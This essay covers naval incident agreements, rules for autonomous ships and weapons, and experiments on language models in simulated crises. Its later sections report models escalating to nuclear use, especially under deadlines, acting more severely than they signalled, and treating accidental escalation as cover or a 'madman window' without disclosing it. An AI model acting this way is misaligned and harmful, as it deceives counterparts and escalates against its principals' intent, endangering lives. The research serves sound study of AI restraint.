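The United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in restraint mostly because of geography and politics. Each had fleets and spy ships within the other's reach, so each could retaliate for harassment, and neither wanted a collision to lead to a nuclear war. Captains also had a personal interest, since they could drown if they misjudged a game of chicken.

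Simple rules let each side check whether the other complied. A photograph can show a gun pointing at a ship, whether a person or a machine aimed it. But officers had to interpret "well clear" and "embarrassing", and they relied partly on a shared idea of good seamanship.

The complaints procedure relied on people ashore. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* describes how Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel, preparing the American delegation for the first review in 1973, told its members not to brag or try to learn secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. A year later in Moscow, Alekseyev had Weinel's luggage delivered within minutes.

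The Soviet navy also had its own reason to protect the arrangement. An American delegate observed that dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. In 1980 its officers kept reminding the Americans that it was not the navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

The agreement worked by changing what captains did at sea. Protests in Washington or Moscow led to orders to the fleet, and captains used their judgement to apply them in situations the orders did not describe. Soviet leaders also worried about captains' judgement in 1972.

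### The rules spread

The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that signed similar agreements with Moscow, from Britain in 1986 to Turkey in 2004. Most of the later texts also ban dangerous use of lasers. The US-Russian review also continued, and the U.S. Navy (2021) published a photograph of the two delegations signing papers in Moscow that May.

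In 1989 the American and Soviet military chiefs signed a wider accord, the United Nations' text of which is the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990). It covers armed forces on land, at sea and in the air, in peacetime, and deals with four kinds of activity:

- entering the other side's territory by mistake or because of an emergency
- using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment
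- hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area" that both have agreed to designate
- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could cause harm

The last item covers jamming. Forces that detect harmful interference may tell the other side, which must stop if it finds that its own activities are the cause. Jamming can block the complaint itself. Under the accord, crews without radio contact are therefore to use visual signals and to reach other units of their own forces, which can pass the message on. The accord would probably not have covered the 1988 collision, because the American ships entered the disputed waters on purpose.

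The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in 1998, but it mainly provides for meetings. Redden and Saunders call it vaguer than INCSEA and say it lacks detailed rules of the road. American officers wanted to use the meetings to prevent close calls, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss wider political and military issues. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing, and China held its crew for eleven days. The two sides discussed the collision at a special meeting under the agreement that September.

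More specific rules came in 2014. In April the navies of the western Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which 21 countries have joined, including China and the United States. It provides standard signals and radio procedures, and advises commanders not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar. The code is voluntary, and China had opposed earlier versions that seemed to have legal force. In November the American and Chinese defence ministries signed memorandums on notice of major military activities and on conduct in encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. These agreements did not settle whether American forces may spy near China's coast. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* made this point about CUES.

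### The case against an agreement with China

Pedrozo, who advised on the 1998 agreement, argued in 2012 that the United States should not sign an INCSEA with China, partly because the deal would treat a much weaker navy as an equal and might help that navy win a larger budget. At the time, China had no aircraft carriers in service and the United States had eleven. China has since commissioned three and built the world's largest navy by number of ships, so this argument is now far less persuasive.

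Pedrozo's legal argument has held up better. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted freedom to sail and spy across the world's oceans, whereas China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Pedrozo expected China to use negotiations to demand minimum distances and then to end surveillance in the zone altogether. Soviet negotiators made a similar demand during the INCSEA talks, but the Americans refused and both sides signed anyway, which partly answers his concern. Pedrozo doubted that an American delegation would hold out as firmly against China.

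A navy-to-navy agreement would also miss many of the vessels involved. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. The 1989 accord suggests a partial remedy. It defines armed forces to include the Soviet Border Troops and the US Coast Guard, and a new agreement could name China's coast guard in the same way. Fishing boats and cargo ships acting on government orders would be much harder to include, since the government can deny having given the orders.

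Finally, Pedrozo thought new rules were unnecessary. When a journalist asked in 2011 about an incidents agreement with China, the head of the US Navy replied, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." A December 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute reached a similar conclusion, but on the grounds that later US-China understandings already contain the mechanisms that made INCSEA work.

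Redden and Saunders agree that missing rules are not the main problem. They think China harasses American surveillance ships to make the missions riskier and so persuade the United States to stop them. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more". If China wants the risk of a collision, it has little reason to accept a rule that removes it. Some Soviet harassment before 1972 was also meant to create risk, but Soviet leaders changed their minds once their own ships were exposed and they feared where an accident might lead. In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought China might change its mind too within 10 to 15 years, as its navy became more active far from home.

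### A ban on guns in the Himalayas

India and China, which disagree about where their Himalayan border runs, have tested a much simpler rule under worse conditions. In a 1996 agreement, they promised not to open fire or use explosives within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces.

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with stones and clubs. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths among its own troops. India's foreign minister said that the Indian troops carried firearms but did not use them, in keeping with the agreements.

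The ban held during the deadliest clash on that border in decades. It probably stopped the fight from turning into a gun battle, although nobody can know what the soldiers would have done without it. It did not stop the killing, because it restricted only some weapons and soldiers beat men to death with others. The ban weakened afterwards. India reportedly gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms, and in September each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first gunfire there in 45 years.

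## How can a rule against escalation be written for a machine?

India and China's ban on gunfire near their border could be written as code almost as it stands, because it names an act and a distance. INCSEA's duty to stay "well clear" gives no distance, so a programmer must first decide what the machine measures, what it does at each reading, and what it does when the reading is wrong.

### Seven kinds of rule

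The simplest rule forbids an act outright. Blue's ship can obey a ban on targeting radar by monitoring only its own radar, which no jammer can hide from it. A ban on pointing guns at Red is a little harder to obey because the ship also needs Red's position. But a ban doesn't prevent similar acts that it leaves out. INCSEA's list of weapons omits targeting radar, so a program rewarded for driving intruders away could learn to use the radar while still complying with the list.

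A minimum-distance rule requires knowing the position of both craft, and either craft can change the distance between them. A ship travelling at 15 metres a second cannot stay two kilometres away from an aircraft approaching at 200 metres a second. Closed areas do not move, and CNAS recommends defining some for armed uncrewed systems. The ship must still know its own position to avoid them. If jamming could shift its position estimate by 300 metres, it has to stay 300 metres further out.

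A cap limits how strong a response may be. It can be relative, such as a response gain below 1, or absolute, such as a ban on anything stronger than a warning flare. A relative cap depends on measuring Red's last act correctly, while an absolute cap holds even if the ship misjudges that act. Neither kind limits a fleet's combined response well if it applies to each ship separately. If each of ten ships may fire one warning shot, Red may face ten in a minute.

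A machine needs only a clock to follow a rule that delays its responses. If Blue's ship waits 30 seconds before each response, escalation from an exercise to an attack in the reaction model takes about five minutes instead of ten seconds, even when Red answers at once. That might be long enough for an officer to notice. But a missile fired from six kilometres away at 300 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds, so the rule has to let the ship shoot at missiles without waiting, despite the risk of a mistake like those of the Patriot batteries in Iraq.

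A designer can also require a person's approval for any act above a set level. The agent has to classify its next act correctly and reach someone who can answer. If the level is low, officers may get so many requests that they approve them by habit, but a high level lets the agent take many alarming actions without asking. The rule is also useless in the strait, because the ship has no link there.

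The ship therefore needs a default for lost communications, which can take effect after, say, 60 seconds without an authenticated message. Red gains something from jamming under any default. If the ship goes home, Red can clear the strait with a transmitter. If it carries on with full authority to fire, jamming removes human control just when it is needed in a crisis. Holding fire and continuing on a published course seems the least bad choice, since jamming then gains Red little and looks less like the start of an attack.

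Finally, a rule could require the ship to signal and withdraw when an encounter gets too close. The rule needs a clear trigger, an exit route and a signal that Red's machine can recognise without radio, such as a pattern of lights. CNAS also wants a way for uncrewed craft to show that their owners have lost control of them. But a signal is easy to fake, and a state could switch on the "out of control" light before a deliberate ramming.

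### Writing rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. The Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced it to computing in 1977 as a way to reason about programs that run indefinitely. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until". Later versions add deadlines and measured quantities. Two rules for Blue's ship might read:

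always (range to Red < 10 km → targeting radar off)

always (range to Red < 5 km → signal light on within 10 s)

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". A program can check such a rule at every moment of an encounter, or afterwards from a recording. Any action the rule requires should have a deadline. If a rule only requires the ship to withdraw "eventually", nobody can ever show that the ship has broken it, because it might still withdraw later.

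One variant, signal temporal logic, also measures the margin by which a machine kept or broke a rule. If the minimum distance is 2,000 metres and the ship's closest approach was 2,150, the margin is 150 metres. If the closest approach was 1,850, the margin is −150 metres. Testers can have a computer search thousands of simulated encounters for the one with the smallest margin, which finds weak rules much faster than waiting for an accident.

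Writing the rules in logic also lets designers find contradictions before the ship sails. Suppose Blue's ship must keep 2,000 metres from Red's vessels and stay inside a channel 3,000 metres wide. If a Red vessel sits in the middle, the ship can pass at a distance of at most 1,500 metres. A solver can find this conflict automatically, but only if the model includes the channel.

### Filtering actions, or limiting their average cost

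A rule in logic describes acceptable behaviour but doesn't enforce it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to enforce such a rule on a program that learns, using a filter called a shield between the program and the world. Before training starts, a computer works out every situation from which the program can still obey the rule, whatever its surroundings do next. The shield then blocks any action that would take the program outside those situations.

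One of their examples is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds up to two litres a second, and after each switch the valve has to stay in its new position for three seconds, so opening it could add six litres before anyone can close it. In a 100-litre tank, the filter therefore has to block the valve from opening once the water reaches about 94 litres. A filter on Blue's ship would have to look ahead in the same way, because a ship takes time to turn.

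The proof depends on the model of the surroundings. If the designers assume that Red's aircraft never flies faster than 200 metres a second and it flies at 300, the proof no longer applies. If they assume that it might do anything, the computer will report that no ship can guarantee staying a given distance away from it. A filter can therefore guarantee that the ship's radar stays off, but it can guarantee a distance between the two machines only if the assumptions about the aircraft hold.

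A different method gives the program a budget. The program tries to earn the highest expected reward, subject to

expected cost ≤ d,

where the designer decides what counts as a cost and sets the limit d. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the mathematics, and many methods for training safer robots build on it. The approach is useful for things like fuel or wear, where an occasional excess does no great harm.

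It is a poor way to forbid a first shot. Suppose firing first costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per patrol. A program may then fire first on one patrol in 100. Over 500 patrols a year, that is five first shots on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

The average also treats all patrols alike. A program would stay within the limit if it behaved perfectly on 99 quiet patrols and used its whole allowance on the hundredth, during a crisis, when firing first brings the most reward.

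Many training methods enforce the limit with a penalty that rises while average escalation is above the limit and falls when it is not. But in each encounter the program still weighs the penalty against its mission, which a non-escalation constraint is supposed to prevent.

Setting d to zero may not prevent every first shot. Because the cost is never negative, a true average of zero would mean it practically never occurs, but developers estimate the average from a limited number of trials. If a program never fires first in 1,000 simulated patrols, its true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), which would mean one or two first shots a year for the same fleet. Red may also act in ways the simulations did not include.

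A sensible design would use both methods, with a filter for the few acts that must never happen and a budget for the rest. Even the filter depends on sensor data, so a ship that wrongly detects an incoming missile may fire first while its software records the shot as return fire.

### What cars and merchant ships have already done

Drivers have their own vague duty, to keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned it into a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as it can. The car behind might accelerate during its reaction time and then brake only moderately. The minimum gap is

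vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to manage, and B is the front car's hardest braking. With both cars at 20 metres a second, a reaction time of one second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres.

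RSS has similar formulas for sideways distance, and principles such as not cutting in recklessly and giving way even to a driver who takes the right of way wrongly. It can be proved within the model that no cars will collide if all of them obey these rules. If a car disobeys, the record shows which one. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that such models must make about other road users but doesn't set their values.

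Rival navies could divide the work the same way, with engineers supplying the formula and negotiators bargaining over the values of a, b and B. The guarantee would not apply, because RSS assumes that other drivers stay within reasonable limits, and no following distance protects a car from a driver who wants to ram it. RSS could still give Blue a clear record of who was at fault, which the INCSEA delegations also needed every year.

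Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff translated the COLREGS rules for two powered ships at sea into temporal logic in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021). They had to replace ordinary seafaring words with adjustable numbers, such as the smallest turn that the other ship can be expected to notice. They checked the formal rules against recorded tracks of more than 1,200 vessels in three American coastal areas.

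*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) used the rules as a filter on a learning program that steers a ship. In simulated close encounters, the program never collided or broke the formalised rules, during training or afterwards. Programs without the filter often did both, even when their reward included a term for obeying the rules. This is fairly direct evidence that filters work better than penalties, at least in simulation.

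Krasowski, Althoff and two colleagues extended the work to traffic among many ships in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025). Each simulated ship works out which rules apply, picks waypoints that comply and follows them. They tested 4,049 critical situations. When all the ships used the model, none collided and about 97 per cent reached their destination. In other runs, some ships followed recorded tracks or dangerous tracks made by hand. No ship in these tests adapted its moves to force another to break the rules, as Blue must expect Red to do.

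### Turning "well clear" into numbers

Blue's designers now have to write conditions for "remain well clear and do not simulate attacks". Since the ship cannot control the aircraft, they try to limit only what the ship does. Every number in the table is illustrative.

| Aim | Condition for Blue's ship |
|---|---|
| Distance | Within 2,000 m of a Red craft, do not move towards it |
| Closing speed | From 2,000 to 5,000 m, do not move towards it faster than 5 m/s |
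| Weapon pointing | Within 10 km, keep guns and launchers at least 30° away from its direction |
| Targeting radar | Within 10 km, keep it off |
| Signal | Show the agreed lights within 10 s of a Red craft coming inside 5,000 m |
| Self-defence | The weapon and radar limits lift while two different kinds of sensor track an object that has left the Red craft and is heading for the ship. The ship may fire at the object but not at the craft |

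The conditions work well for the approach the designers had in mind. Red's aircraft starts 20 kilometres away and flies at the ship at 200 metres a second, while the ship steams across its path at 10 metres a second. After 50 seconds the aircraft is 10 kilometres away, so the ship's radar must be off and its gun must point elsewhere. After 75 seconds the aircraft is five kilometres away, and the ship's lights come on by the 85th second. At 100 seconds the aircraft passes just behind the ship and flies on. The ship has broken no condition and can prove this from its log. If its gun turns at 30 degrees a second, pointing it away delays the ship's response to a real attack by about one second.

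Now suppose the aircraft slows to 100 metres a second and circles the ship at a distance of 1,500 metres. One circle takes about 94 seconds. For half of that time the aircraft is somewhere ahead of the ship, so a ship on a steady course is moving towards it and breaks the first condition. The aircraft's direction from the ship changes by almost four degrees a second, which is too fast for the ship to turn away, so the ship can comply only by stopping.

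A filter would therefore stop the ship. If the gun stays still, the aircraft flies through its forbidden 60-degree arc for about 16 seconds in every circle. If the gun keeps turning to avoid this, Red may think it is tracking the aircraft. Meanwhile, a current of one metre a second will carry the stopped ship into Red's closed waters, 1,800 metres away, in 30 minutes. Red has not fired, and an aircraft circling a stationary ship never moves towards it, so Red could claim to be obeying the same distance condition.

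Blue's designers could repair the rule by borrowing from the COLREGS duty to hold course and speed. They could always allow the ship to do that, and forbid only changes of course or speed that would reduce the predicted distance of closest approach. They could likewise ban turning a gun towards Red's aircraft, without restricting the angle that results when the aircraft moves. The ship could then steam on while the aircraft circles it.

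Red's aircraft next releases a small camera drone, which flies towards the ship at 30 metres a second. Radar and camera both correctly track an object that has left the aircraft and is heading for the ship, so the self-defence exception applies and Blue may open fire. Adding a minimum speed to the exception would not separate attack drones from harmless ones, because Shahed attack drones cruise at only about 50 metres a second and many harmless surveillance drones fly faster than that.

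The circling aircraft exposed a badly worded condition that better testing would probably have caught. The camera drone is a harder problem because Blue cannot measure what the drone is for.

### Should the rule be exact or vague?

An experienced officer would recognise the circling aircraft as harassment without measuring anything. A vague standard such as "well clear" leaves room for that kind of judgement, so it covers tricks that nobody foresaw. But it also lets each side decide afterwards that its own machine behaved properly.

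Exact limits can be checked from a radar track, but they also let a rival see how far it can go. If the minimum distance is 2,000 metres, Red can keep an aircraft at 2,001 all day. An adversary agent that learns by trial and error might discover this tactic without anyone at Red's headquarters intending it. Pedrozo's objection to fixed distances in INCSEA applies to machines as well.

Civil aviation has used numbers to define a rule for drones. Pilots have long had to stay "well clear" of other aircraft by looking out of the window, which a drone cannot do in the same way. RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, therefore defined the phrase for drones. In one common case, two aircraft are no longer well clear when they are about 35 seconds or less from their closest approach, are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and are within 450 feet vertically. Including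 time helps because a fast aircraft is dangerous from further away. At a closing speed of 200 metres a second, two aircraft 35 seconds apart are still seven kilometres from each other.

Navies could combine exact limits with a standard. The machine would follow the limits, and officers from both sides would meet to judge patterns such as an aircraft that spends every day at 2,001 metres. A limit on total time nearby, say ten minutes an hour within three kilometres, would catch some of these patterns automatically, though Red could still use its ten minutes.

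### When self-defence conflicts with keeping clear

With the camera drone 50 seconds away, Blue's ship has two conflicting duties. It must keep clear, which means turning away with the radar off, but it must also defend itself, which may mean turning on the radar and aiming the gun. A filter that enforces both duties could block every available action, even though the software would still have to do something.

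The usual solution is to rank the rules by priority. COLREGS includes such a ranking, since it lets a captain depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Krasowski and Althoff also had to rank their formalised rules, because several can apply at once. For an uncrewed ship, designers might put avoiding harm to people first, then not firing first, then avoiding collisions, then keeping clear, with the ship's survival and its mission last. Many officers would object to ranking survival so low. Rules of engagement commonly treat self-defence as a right that other orders do not remove, and a ship that is not allowed to protect itself is an attractive target.

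Ranking an uncrewed ship's survival low makes sense only while no lives depend on the ship. The order of priority should therefore change when the ship is protecting a crewed one, and its software needs data that show when this is the case.

How designers word the exception matters more than where they rank it. Almost any close approach could qualify if the ship may act on hostile intent, but a ship that must wait for a hostile act will sometimes react too late.

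Blue can reduce the conflict by using its defences in stages. When the drone appears, the ship turns away, signals and readies its decoys. It switches on the targeting radar only if the drone keeps coming, and fires only when the drone is 300 metres, or ten seconds, away. A harmless drone has 40 seconds to turn round before the ship fires. Waiting makes Blue somewhat less safe, because a ship is less likely to stop an attack at 300 metres than at 1,500.

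### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In mid-August, the department, now called the Department of War, still showed the text of 25 January 2023 in its official list, *DoW Directives*.

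The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The term includes unacceptable collateral damage. A weapon must complete an engagement within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Designers must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, including failures caused by jamming, decoys or fake signals. They only have to reduce them to "acceptable levels", and the directive rules out interpreting this as a requirement to make a weapon as safe as possible by never firing it.

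Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The officials check the plans for tests against realistic enemy countermeasures, or the results of those tests. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive never mentions escalation. If Blue's ship were American and shot down Red's aircraft exactly as its commander had planned, the directive would count the engagement as intended even if it started a war. It sets no distances, caps or delays, and no rules for signalling to a rival. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include a spiral between two sides' machines, but the directive doesn't require them to look for one. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed craft, although an unarmed drone can start a crisis by flying too close. Rules of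 engagement may fill some of these gaps, since operators must follow them, but governments keep much of their content secret.

Even the role the directive gives people is easy to misread. In June 2026 a defence official said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called an army colonel "simply wrong" for making a similar claim about the 2012 version.

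Supporters of the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense that it made the approval process clearer without adding major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The quick rewrite led Gallego (2026), a US senator, to warn that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded in haste. Red could try this inexpensively with its camera drone.

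The largest gap for Blue's ship concerns lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed not to choose new targets by themselves when their link failed. The 2023 version dropped that sentence. It also exempts weapons from the senior review if they defend uncrewed vessels against attacking equipment and an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement. No operator can do this in a jammed strait, and the directive does not specify what the weapon should do then, beyond the general duty to stay within its commander's intentions.

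## Do language-model agents keep to limits on escalation?

A ship whose communications are jammed needs a way to work out its commander's intentions so that it can stay within them. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can interpret even a broad order such as "don't start a war". But it may still break an order that it has interpreted correctly.

Militaries are already trying out these models for planning and advice. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five of them in a simulated conflict in July 2023. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, write that American national security agencies have begun using business versions of models such as ChatGPT. One tool, COA-GPT, drafts courses of action for commanders. According to *WARBENCH* (2026), most tests of such systems measure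 tactical success, which reveals little about restraint.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Advice from models still matters, because officers may follow it with little thought. The main experiments so far put models in the role of national leaders or their advisers, so they are only indirect evidence about how a ship's software would behave.

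### Eight nations with nothing forbidden

Several later studies build on the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. In each run, one language model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day every nation chose from the 27 acts on the team's scale, and a second model described the consequences. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model completed ten runs from each of three starting points.

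All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. Escalation scores sometimes rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps. Every model also built up its nations' armed forces, although disarmament was an available action.

Nuclear attacks made up only 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, in which no nation had attacked another beforehand. But the nations took hundreds of actions per simulation, so this was still more than one nuclear attack each time. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any scenario. GPT-4-Base launched about 20 per simulation, once with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training can greatly reduce escalation, though the base version is also bad at following instructions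 of any kind.

The nations had conflicting goals and no orders to hold back, so the experiment measured what models choose when everything is allowed. It did not test whether they obey a limit.

### An order that put restraint third

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing obedience and also compared the models with people. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in separate games. The players first recommended rules of engagement, including rules for a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the players planned what to do next.

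GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible acts about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Payne says this study showed that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but the mixed results don't support such a strong claim.

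The briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without this list. With it, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire until fired upon. The models thus showed less restraint when told to avoid escalation, presumably because the list ranked protecting American forces higher. An instruction such as "Defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" could have the same effect if a model treats the first half as more important.

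### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne tested more recent models in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next action. It then announced an action and chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The side with the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

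| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because Payne counts every act valued at 450 or more, a range that includes two threats of strategic attack. Even so, the models treated small nuclear strikes as an ordinary option and mostly stopped short of destroying cities.

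One scenario resembled a false alarm. Both sides read in their briefings that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that only decisive nuclear action could save them. In one such game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In another, Claude wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to avoid. Its first move was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

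Threats seldom led the rival to de-escalate. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. The rival de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases after acts above the tactical threshold.

No model chose any of the eight options for concessions or surrender, even when it was losing badly. Payne concludes that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, only less violence. This is slightly too strong, since the models chose to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves. The rules partly explain the lack of concessions, because a concession automatically lost ground to any rival that did more, whereas a real government can gain something from a concession, such as a ceasefire.

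But the rules cannot fully explain the escalation, because GPT-5.2 showed restraint under them when it had no deadline. Two copies of it once played 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons, while a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

### What a deadline did

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. In one 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

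A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 safe. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and two of the four stories threatened the player's state or government with destruction. Payne acknowledges that the study therefore can't completely isolate the effect of the deadlines.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents chose in each round to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, next best if neither attacked, and worst if it was the only one attacked. The versions of the game differed only in what the agents knew about the ending. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini) played 80 games in each version.

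| Version | Games ending in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two agents, exactly ten rounds announced | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds, messages allowed | 42.5% |

The models' written reasoning often followed the textbook argument that both agents should attack in round ten because no rounds follow it. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason for restraint in round nine, and so on back to round one. Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but all its games with a known ending finished in an attack.

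The result with messages is encouraging, but the prospect of talking probably explains most of the improvement, which came before either agent had read a message from the other. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round, and 33 of the 34 attacks in that version came in the first. In the basic game, 51 of the 80 games ended in the first round. In the strait, jamming has cut the radio link, so the agents have no prospect of talking.

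Patrols face deadlines, such as an ultimatum that expires at noon or fuel that will run out in an hour. Testers should therefore include deadlines in their tests, even for a model that has behaved well in hundreds of encounters without a deadline.

### Forty-six accidents that nobody admitted

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an act on the nuclear part of the ladder, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an act one to three steps more severe. The program disclosed the accident only to the side that had it, so the rival saw just the more severe act. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

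No model told its rival that an act had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so, so we can't tell from these games whether a rival would have believed an explanation. Some models instead looked for an advantage in the accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "'madman' window", because the rival might now think it unpredictable. Claude reasoned that an accident could "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move.

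The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude's signals had become unreliable, but attributed this to Claude's tendency to escalate and did not consider a malfunction. Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character when circumstances caused it.

Yet suspicion was reasonable in these games. In the middle of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions were more severe than its signals 70 per cent of the time, while the chance of an accident was never above 15 per cent. Either side could also have easily faked an explanation, and the simulation gave the other no way to check it, whereas American and Soviet officers could at least argue over the evidence at their annual reviews.

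Designers could have separate software, rather than the model, decide when to explain an accident. The software could detect that the ship had done something its agent did not order and immediately send the other side a fault report. The report would be more convincing if it included data that the other side could compare with its own recordings.

The accidents also show why a limit needs a margin. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice without choosing it. In one game it chose a final warning, and in the other a series of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents moved both acts to the top of the ladder. If an accident can add up to three steps, an agent that must never reach the top has to stop at least four steps below it. On this ladder, that would rule out everything above a single nuclear attack on a military base in the rival's homeland.

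### Fifty words about de-escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users can make a model less aggressive. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Some versions changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and others added about 50 words to the instructions.

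| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Model first writes how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

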